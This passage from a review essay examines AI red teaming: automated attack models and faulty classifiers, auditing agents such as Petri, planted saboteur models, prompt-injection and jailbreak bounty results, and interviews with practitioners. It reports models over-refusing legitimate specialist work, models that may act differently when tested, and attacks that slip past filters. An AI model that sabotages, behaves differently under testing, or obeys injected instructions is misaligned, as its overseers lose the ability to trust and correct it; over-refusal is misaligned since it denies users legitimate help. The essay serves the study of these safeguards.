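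Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because the red model gets a reward for any reply the classifier scores as offensive, even when the classifier is wrong. Under Perez and colleagues' formula, a harmless reply with a score of 0.99 would get twice the reward of an offensive one with a score of 0.9. The red model could then learn to write questions that confuse the classifier. Beutel and colleagues describe this as an open problem for the field.

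In Hong and colleagues' test of Llama 2, a chatbot that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, the red model asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The chatbot politely answered that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. This reply is unhelpful and wrong but not toxic, yet the classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.99. The researchers counted the question as one of 196 successes. In most of the 14 examples they print, the reply is similarly confused rather than hateful.

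Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to provoke toxic replies from the same chatbot, and nobody got a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers saw this as a sign that automated red teaming can find much that people miss. But given that aim, the participants had no reason to ask the kind of odd question that misleads a classifier.

In another check, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge replies from a different chatbot that their main classifier had already scored. The classifier had labelled 44.5% of the replies toxic, and GPT-4 agreed on just over half of those (23.6% of all replies). The paper gives the classifier's precision as 0.71, but that number matches its results for non-toxic replies.

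A judge can also miss real failures, which weakens a clean result. If the judge detects half of the failures, the 3/n bound doubles, and 10,000 clean tests are compatible with 600,000 failures in a billion conversations.

The same difficulty affects tests of recent models. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 against the safety claims in their system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model. The researchers used software to make small wording changes to 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, producing 1,836 new versions. Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three classifiers voted on whether the models had complied with any of the new versions after refusing the original.

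The classifiers flagged 312 cases. Three researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed only 19, or 6%. The change of wording, rather than the classifiers, caused 159 of the false alarms. It had removed the harmful intent, so the model had done nothing wrong by answering.

In a sample of all the new versions, 89% kept their harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 flagged cases did. A well-behaved model answers requests that have accidentally become harmless, so a search for failures collects these faulty tests along with the real failures. Checking only a random sample of tests would therefore have made the results look far more reliable than they were.

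The 19 confirmed failures still contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test in this way. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed them for another when the request was worded differently. There may have been more failures, because nobody checked the replies that the classifiers had passed. Outsiders cannot test 27 of the 56 claims in the system cards by talking to the model, because those claims concern matters such as how an internal component behaves.

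### Agents as auditors and as targets

Since 2025, automated red teaming has moved from single questions to long interactions in which one AI agent investigates another model. A prominent example is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results when the target model tries to use a tool, such as an email account. A judge model then scores the target's behaviour. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first tests, on 14 leading models, found problems including deception.

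Anthropic has used its testing tool Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). In May 2026 it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit. This should make it easier for outsiders to trust the tool, although each company still decides how to use it on unreleased models.

A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and a clean result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic.

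Researchers can test an audit by planting a problem and seeing whether the auditors find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. This is better evidence than a count of flagged replies because the researchers knew the correct answers. But they had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test was easier than finding a model that conceals its aims.

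Scores from auditing agents also depend on the auditor. The auditor in *ANCHOR* (2026) works with real agent software that takes real actions, whereas Petri simulates the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13 for harm and risk with Petri and 82 with *ANCHOR*'s auditor. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model did not raise the score. *ANCHOR* attributes the remaining difference to its auditor's special training and the software around it. A company that had used only Petri could have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

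*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the background material given to Petri's auditors, such as a codebase or transcripts of the target model's earlier behaviour, can change how much unwanted behaviour they draw out. Two companies that both report "a Petri audit" may therefore have run quite different tests.

Other projects test whether an attacker can take control of an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) counts the combinations of risk and attack strategy that its tests cover, and the number was still rising as the software generated more tests. The paper treats this as a sign of variety in the tests. It also means that a company that stopped testing earlier would have missed some combinations.

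*AutoPI* (2026) generates its tests from a list of attack types, then uses the same list to measure how many types the tests cover. The paper notes that this could be circular, since any type missing from the list would be missing from both the tests and the score. As a check, it removes the specific names and goals from the successful attacks and measures how much the remaining text varies, without using the list. This can show whether the attacks really differ from one another, but not whether they resemble future attacks.

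### What human testers still add

People can recognise harms that an automated judge would overlook, particularly when the harm depends on who is affected. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied this with 225 human red teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with a company chatbot. Software assembled each tester's instructions from up to five elements: the rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be, the situation to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The random combinations spread the tests more evenly than if testers had chosen their own approach.

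Two other people judged each conversation and explained their reasons. If they disagreed strongly, a third read both explanations and gave a verdict. For hate speech, judges who belonged to the targeted group decided that the chatbot had broken the rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. Judges from the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. For the separate rule on stereotypes, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

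Members of the targeted group were not noticeably better than other people at provoking the chatbot. This suggests that a company with a limited budget should prioritize choosing suitable judges. A classifier trained on majority opinion would probably reproduce the judgments of people outside the group, so a red model rewarded by that classifier would get little reward for finding failures that only group members notice.

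The random combinations also showed that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. Separate tests for race and gender would have missed this, because the chatbot was no more likely to produce stereotypes about any one race or gender than about the others.

Human testers also overlook some kinds of problems. Weidinger and colleagues compared their collection of conversations with two earlier ones, from Anthropic and from a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, and with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They used software to sort all the conversations by topic. The table shows the share of each collection that fell under five of the 20 topics.

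| Topic | Flagged by real users | *STAR* | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0% | less than 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The three red teams focused on different risks, and all largely missed the ordinary requests for advice that accounted for almost a third of users' complaints. Part of the gap arose because the *STAR* testers, unlike real users, could not upload files. Complaints also miss some harms, because someone who gets help with a crime is unlikely to flag the conversation, and someone who receives bad medical advice may not realise it is bad.

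## Whether fixing what red teams find makes models safer

Red teaming makes a model safer only if the company acts on the failures it finds. Developers usually train the model on those failures, or add a separate classifier that blocks similar requests, and then attack the system again. The before-and-after figures that companies publish mostly show large improvements. The strength of this evidence depends largely on whether the second round used new attacks and on how many harmless requests the repaired system refuses.

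### Training on attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large test at Anthropic, in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

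The assistant came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

- The plain model had one sample conversation to imitate and no safety measures.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model generated 16 replies, and the worker saw only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful.
- The feedback-trained model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusted it to earn high ratings from the same scoring model.

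The scoring model had learned what counts as harmful from the workers' choices between pairs of replies, so the last two types of model used the red team's work directly. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had.

The researchers compared the models by the assistant's worst reply in each conversation, as judged by the scoring model. Only among the feedback-trained models were larger models harder to attack. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, although the largest feedback-trained model matched it. Ganguli and colleagues thought the replies from models using rejection sampling were often harmless only because they were evasive. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had worked well in their earlier tests on a fixed set of inputs.

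The researchers acknowledge that RLHF had trained the models to score well on the same measure used for the main result, which weakens that result. The workers' own ratings do not have this problem, and they showed no clear trend with model size. But those ratings were also unreliable. When three other people reviewed 1,000 of the attacks, agreement about how well each had succeeded was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

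The experiment supports the view that feedback training works better in larger models, but it cannot show how much red teaming contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a feedback-trained model whose scoring model had learned only from ordinary conversations. The 38,961 attacks also omitted some kinds that Anthropic's staff knew to be successful, and no worker tried to misuse the models' ability to write code.

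### Llama 2 before and after

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of chatbots, comes closer to the missing comparison. Meta's researchers compared two versions of the chatbot from partway through training, only one of which had adversarial prompts in its RLHF. That version scored higher for safety and about the same for helpfulness. In a second experiment, they held the number of helpfulness examples at about 900,000 and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. The chatbot gave fewer very unsafe replies as they added more safety examples.

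These experiments are good evidence that adversarial examples make a difference beyond the effect of feedback training in general. But the company again used its own scoring model to judge the results.

Meta also had more than 350 people attack the chatbots, in rounds over several months, and used their conversations for further training. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the number of prompts that drew a reply breaking Meta's rules fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour.

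This figure is more convincing than a score from a model, because people were looking for new ways to attack. But there was no control group, such as a version that received the same amount of training without the red team's findings. The figure also understates the improvement if practice made the testers better at attacking, and overstates it if they had used up their best ideas.

*Llama 2* also reports that each new model rejected, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked against the previous one. This is weaker evidence than the first result, though it sounds more impressive.

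### Why known attacks are a poor test of a fix

A chatbot's replies vary, so an attack prompt that worked once may fail the next time even if the model hasn't changed. If testers collect prompts that each work half the time and send them all to the same model again, about half will fail, and a careless developer could report that half the problems were fixed. A fair test would send the prompts to the original model again as well as to the updated one.

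Selecting prompts because the old model failed on them creates a similar illusion. If an old and a new model are equally safe, each failing on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated, a test made up of the old model's failures will make the new model look ten times safer. The old model will fail every time and the new one 10% of the time. A test made up of the new model's failures would show the reverse.

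When a company trains a model on the prompts its red team found, retesting with those prompts can overstate the improvement, because the model may learn to recognise their wording without learning to refuse the kind of request they contain. Suppose 60 of 100 known prompts succeed against a model, and only three succeed after the company trains the model on them, a fall of 95%. The company then tries 100 new prompts that are just as hard. Sixty succeed against the old model and 45 against the new one, a fall of 25%. The second result is much closer to what an attacker with a new idea will face.

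| | Successes before the patch | Successes after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 known prompts | 60 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 new prompts | 60 | 45 | 25% |

Developers can get the second figure by keeping some prompts out of training. Even this figure may make the fix look better than it is if the same people or software wrote both the training prompts and the held-out ones. Real attackers can also see what the system blocks and try something else, and defences have often worked less well against attackers who adapt to them.

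A perfect score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Hong and colleagues got apparently toxic replies from a Llama 2 chatbot that had given none on a standard set of prompts, although their classifier had wrongly labeled some of those replies as toxic.

### Filters that people were paid to break

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a different kind of repair at Anthropic. They left the chatbot unchanged and added two classifiers. One checked requests, and the other checked replies and could stop a reply partway through. A language model generated most of the classifiers' training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Automated red teaming, following Perez and colleagues' approach, supplied further attacks.

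The researchers tested two versions in different ways:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | About 183 active testers, for an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 attempts generated by software, using techniques absent from the training data |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give | Success fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them |
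| Effect on ordinary users | Refused about 44% of traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than before |
| Extra computing | Not the focus of the test | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by people competing for rewards of up to $15,000, but it refused 44% of requests, too many for a commercial chatbot. The later version was practical but had been tested only by software. Sharma and colleagues disclose this, but a reader who remembers only the 3,000 hours in their summary and the 0.38-point rise in refusals could easily think that one system had achieved both.

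The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' attacks against the chatbot with different layers of protection. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with the usual safety training, 2% with the first classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Because the attacks stayed the same, the differences show what each layer contributed. The 16% rate is low, probably because the testers had often changed the question while wording their requests to get past the classifiers.

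One tester seemed to have answered all ten questions. This happened because a software error let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the error.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts to attack a practical version of the two-classifier design. Each of these attacks obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, and four of them worked on all eight. The researchers then redesigned the system to judge each reply together with the request that prompted it. In the final version, a low-compute check on the model's internal activity passes suspicious conversations to a more thorough classifier. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on this version and found one high-risk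 vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

This is stronger evidence than most, because the company found a weakness, fixed it, and paid people to look for new vulnerabilities. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate reliably. At the old rate, testers would have found about four on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounties and target questions also changed during the programme.

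The result also depends on who is attacking. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack on an intermediate version that worked on all eight questions. Testers with more expertise outside the programme succeeded, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Figures for 2026 models

Recent system cards use harder tests than a list of old prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two. The first is a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. The second uses attackers that differ from those used in training and adjust their approach over several turns. The model counts as safe in the second test only if it withstands all of a given number of attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

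OpenAI acknowledges that comparing Astra with earlier models on the fixed set gives Astra an advantage, because the attackers wrote the prompts while trying to break those earlier models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads) suggest that the size of the measured improvement depends on the test. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming agent. On OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a reduction of 94%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, an outside testing company, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a reduction of 69%. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the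 tests measure failure differently, but a smaller gain on an outside test would be expected when the developer's own test resembles its training. The Gray Swan attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of red teaming. Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in its training data and in how OpenAI graded its behaviour during training, and some of the improvement may come from those differences.

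A newer model can do worse than earlier ones on some safety measures. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with stricter safeguards on Fable and looser ones on Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the result, but a business that uses different instructions may not get the same benefit.

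### The cost of refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Evidence that a fix works must therefore include how many harmless requests the system now refuses. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their first designs until each refused 0.1% of the same set of user conversations, then compared how well the designs resisted attack.

If the refusal rate rises by 0.38 percentage points, a model will refuse 3,800 more times in a million conversations. Suppose ten of those million conversations came from someone seeking a chemical weapon. Even with a filter that caught all ten, nearly all the other refusals would be mistakes. Society might reasonably accept that many mistakes to block help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but not to block a rude joke.

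Wrongful refusals also mainly affect certain users. Sharma and colleagues found that they rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Meta found the same pattern with Llama 2, whose chatbot wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests but a far larger share of 210 harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Both rates rose as Meta added safety data.

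The average rate at which safeguards trigger can understate how often they affect specialists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of AI agents, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another company's tests. Both accounts can be right, because benchmarks contain many more specialist questions than everyday use does. Blocked requests went to a less capable Claude model, so users could still get an answer. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger by mistake less often than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's.

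Better training can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI warned before the launch that the extra safeguards around Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. This can make people less safe, for example if an engineer can't get help finding a flaw and it stays open to attack.

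### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers argue that making an attack slower and more difficult is itself a benefit, though skilled testers keep finding ways through and a critic could say that these repairs only postpone failure. If each attempt at a jailbreak has the same, independent chance of success, the average number of attempts an attacker needs is one divided by that chance. A fix that lowers the chance from 2% to 0.5% would therefore raise the average from 50 attempts to 200. At five minutes each, the average time would rise from about four hours to about 17, and many people would give up.

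Cunningham and colleagues' results partly support this reply. The testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of the four attacks that worked on all eight questions. Against the first redesigned system, the only such attack took 100 hours to find. But the one serious vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours, so the time needed did not rise steadily with each improvement.

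Attacks that get past a model's filters may also make its answers worse. Two attacks that evaded the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Someone who needs accurate technical instructions would gain much less from a model weakened this way, although the researchers warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

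The quality of the answers an attacker gets matters most for tasks with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, roughly the rate their most successful tester achieved. If a project has ten steps and partial answers are useless, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance could be much higher, since a partial answer may be enough for someone who can fill in the rest from a textbook.

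The argument that fixes help by making attacks take more effort is weaker against attackers who use software to make thousands of attempts. It also fails if the first person to find a method publishes it, because others can then use it without repeating the work.

### Fewer successful attacks and less harm

An attack success rate measures how often attacks get a bad reply, but a bad reply does harm only if it gives someone something they can use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix for which this distinction matters. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases.

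By the usual measure, that is an almost complete fix. But Anthropic found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including several much less capable ones, so an attacker stopped by the new classifier could use one of those instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic has an interest in describing the original problem as minor, but it names the other models, so outsiders with access to the same material could check this finding.

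Anthropic has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The attack success rate doesn't measure any of these. If a patch stops 95 prompts that produce insults and misses five that produce working instructions for a serious attack, the success rate falls by 95% but most of the danger remains.

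Attackers' behaviour can also cancel out an improvement. If 20% of 1,000 attempts succeed, attackers succeed 200 times. If a fix cuts the rate to 5% and they respond by trying four times as often, they still succeed 200 times. To show that harm has fallen, a company would have to track misuse outside its tests, before and after the fix. Even then, a fall in detected misuse could mean that attackers had moved to another company's model or learned to avoid detection.

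## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Researchers have studied how companies decide whether to fix problems mainly by asking the people involved. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Most used interviews, and only three observed and questioned people while they worked.

The review's nine authors have all published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it.

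### Progress that practitioners describe

In early studies, many participants first heard of a fairness toolkit when a researcher showed them one, whereas more recent participants often use one already. Fairness testing used to depend on a motivated employee, a chance discovery or a public scandal, and some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias. More recent participants describe regular procedures, and some developers now test out of habit. Companies have also created jobs for AI ethics specialists, set up review committees and, in some cases, made good documentation a performance target for employees.

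Most of this evidence compares different people at different times. For example, Oldfield and colleagues (2024) found that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important than Holstein and colleagues had found in 2019. But the two surveys recruited people differently, so some of the rise may reflect who answered. Vaast (2025) avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They, too, felt that people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously.

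Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where the law already gives companies a reason to test for bias. Even in these fields, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, a gap known as policy–practice decoupling.

### Too little time, and advice that is too general

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and releasing products. Managers assign engineers to model development first. Product teams set the schedule, which may leave bias testers time for only a superficial check. Responsible AI is even harder for start-ups, because they are struggling to survive and have no specialist team. Some practitioners burn out, and others move to work that gets more resources.

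In several studies, practitioners worry that their work is turning into a "check-the-box" exercise. They mostly blame a lack of time and staff, not a plan to deceive the public. A company's compliance can therefore become superficial without anyone intending it, for instance if the company keeps adding required forms but never adds people to act on the answers.

More than 100 papers also describe the available guidance as too general. Bughin (2024) surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, partly because the guidelines did not match particular stages of building a system. Existing tools also concentrate on a model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as what to predict and which data to use. Reuel and colleagues (2025), whom the review also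 cites, want companies to extend their policies from monitoring outputs to governing the whole system.

Similar pressures affect the researchers whose ideas later go into products. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) interviewed 25 of them at several companies. Their relationship with product teams and how strongly their employer valued innovation and speed influenced whether they considered the harm their work might do. Some misunderstood what counts as a social impact or had no support in assessing it.

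### Watching people use a fairness toolkit

Practitioners cannot report mistakes they don't know they are making, so *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* observed 11 of them as they worked with the toolkits. All had encountered fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used a fairness toolkit before. Before the session, each built a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. In the session, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for about half an hour, then tried to use one to assess and improve their model, thinking aloud throughout.

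Nine of the 11 identified sex as a sensitive characteristic. Seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring sensitive information such as sex or address. This often fails because other information, such as a pupil's choice of subjects, can stand in for what is missing. None of the seven considered this.

The toolkits also influenced what participants chose to predict. Seven had first planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to a category, such as "needs tutoring" or "doesn't", after learning that the toolkits supported this better. The switch can discard information that a school needs. For example, a school that can tutor only half of the pupils below a pass mark of 10 could use predicted grades to help a pupil on 3 before one on 9, but a yes-or-no prediction would put both in the same group.

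When writing code, most participants copied it directly from the toolkits' examples. Short sessions encourage this mistake, and people might make it less often with practice. However, in an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem at work. Only five of 31 said that their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

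Participants also wanted help explaining results to colleagues. Several liked a visual dashboard that Fairlearn then offered, because managers could understand it more easily than code. Of 24 survey respondents, 22 said that demand from stakeholders, such as managers or customers, was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. A toolkit that only engineers understand may therefore never get the support it needs to change a product.

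Other practitioners used toolkits in ways that could hide problems. Deng and colleagues report that Balayn and colleagues (2023) found many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant or whether it was suitable. They then used the measures they had picked to try to justify the model as fair.

Two common measures show why this is risky. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and a model selects exactly those 70 people. Equal opportunity compares how often the model selects qualified people in each group. The rate is 100% for both, a perfect result. Disparate impact compares how often the model selects applicants in each group, whether or not they are qualified. The rate is 50% for men and 20% for women, so women are selected at 0.4 times the rate of men. Which measure to trust depends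 partly on whether the label "qualified" is fair.

The more fairness measures a team runs, the easier it is to find a flattering one. If each of ten independent measures had a 30% chance of giving an unfair model a good score, the chance of at least one good score would be 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Real measures overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70.

### What AI ethics staff could change

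Even experienced specialists who understand the measures need someone to act on the results. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. They asked how these people influenced products and where they failed.

The staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely conflicts with a product team's goals, but fixing it can delay a launch or remove a feature. One ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers could see how each change affected both fairness and the business. The participant who described this said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate matter.

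Some companies gave ethics staff more power by requiring a review before release. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before launch and schedule others for later versions. In some reviews, senior leaders read the documents closely and questioned whether a team had selected only its best results. But a participant at a company with well-defined procedures recalled joining a major project three months before launch and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

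Participants described several decisions in which a finding had little effect or only a partial one:

- An ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team kept the feature, which it considered a selling point, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.
- Some faults that dominated the news after generative AI products came out were already known inside the companies, which had not made fixing them a priority.
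- Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a list of blocked words across its systems. The list broke other products, which suggests that nobody had tested it properly.

In the first case, the ethics team's work changed the product, though not in the way the team most wanted. A count of accepted and rejected findings would not show such compromises.

### Why some arguments worked

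Arguments from regulation were the most effective. One participant explained that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by saying the law required a change. A legal requirement turns a vague future harm into a specific cost and gives the product team someone outside the company to worry about. Deng and colleagues found that even laws not yet in force can help staff get money and people.

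Arguments about product quality worked because customers may leave if a chatbot invents facts or insults users, so the ethics team and the product team want the same fix. A public crisis also helped, because managers temporarily gave ethics staff more control. One engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for periods such as elections, which led to a broader project that continued afterwards.

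Arguments based on harm alone were much weaker, because a possible harm is hard to weigh against a promised gain this quarter. If an ethics specialist prevents a harm, the team has little to show for it when budgets are tight. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews.

When practitioners rely on the arguments that succeed inside companies, other responsible-AI work can suffer. At one company, staff who had worked on explaining AI decisions to users moved to legal compliance, leaving less time for their earlier work. Another participant wanted to promote local community content, but the product team resisted because so few users would see it. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work approved if there was no legal risk in the near future and the work made the product perform noticeably worse.

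Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics". It may help rejected job applicants because employment law protects them, but it is less likely to help people who are not customers and suffer a harm that no law covers.

The interviews may understate or overstate the influence of ethics staff, because many participants said they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. A team might have made a change that ethics staff never heard about, or might have already planned a change that ethics staff later recommended. The study also left out company lawyers and policy staff, who apparently had the most power to stop a release.

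### Red teamers whose employers did not want to lose

In many companies, a red team attacks the system while a "blue team", often made up of the system's developers, defends it. Ren and colleagues studied this relationship through 17 interviews with people recruited in China. Ten worked at technology companies, and the others at universities or on government projects. More than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers used the first two interviews to improve their questions, and the counts below come from the other 15.

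Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said it began after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases where it began just before release. By then, a serious finding may mean redesigning a finished product. Ren and colleagues call the reaction to such findings "organizational resistance". One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later.

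Another tester described an exercise on weather-forecasting software. The red team found a way into the system, paused the sensors that supplied its data and produced false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports, which included entertaining details, might be useful for social media promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop. The testers switched off the monitoring features that their attacks relied on, which would have cut the attack success rate to zero, but the blue team had no way to repair the underlying weakness.

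Red-team findings seem to have had more influence when someone outside the company could block the release. A red teamer on a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said the app at first failed to meet the standard for Apple's App Store. This put pressure on everyone, and staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. But the app could not go on sale in the store until the results improved.

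Ren and colleagues call a second obstacle "organizational mediocracy", the habit of doing only what regulators demanded. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. A chatbot can pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary words. The list may also reflect what officials want to suppress more than what would hurt users. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not mind being the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

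The third obstacle, "organizational inertia", came from working too closely with developers. Testers who knew how a model had been trained tended to look for faults where its developers had already thought to look. In another exercise, a manager told the red team to ignore any published attack method, assuming the engineers had already fixed it, so the team never tested that assumption. OpenAI tries old jailbreaks on new models to catch this kind of mistake.

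Some companies also acted on what they learned from users. A team building an AI therapy service found that long psychological questionnaires made users impatient or anxious, so it shortened them, though the shorter versions may be less accurate. When people testing the service showed signs of distress, the team arranged for a counsellor to help.

### The position of the testers

Red teams often had little status. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A junior tester who finds a fault in the basic design has to persuade the higher-ranking people who built it, and it is easier for a manager to tell an intern to stop than to tell a senior engineer.

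The work also affected the testers. Some had to label violent or pornographic material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography left or moved to other tasks, and managers gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. An assessment of whether red teaming helps people should include these effects, which a product's safety record would not show.

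Most of these workplaces differ from the large laboratories whose automated tests appear in system cards. Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the available tools, which they found inaccurate or unsuitable. A laboratory that can run hundreds of thousands of automated attacks has less need for interns to do the testing, but managers there could still resist findings that come late and are expensive to address. Deng and colleagues note that few studies of practitioners have looked inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so researchers do not know how common this resistance is there.

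### How test designers choose what to look for

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-team prompts for language models. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how companies handle findings. It is more useful for understanding how test designers decide what to include. Those decisions matter to companies because they can use the same public collections and can respond only to the failures their tests reveal.

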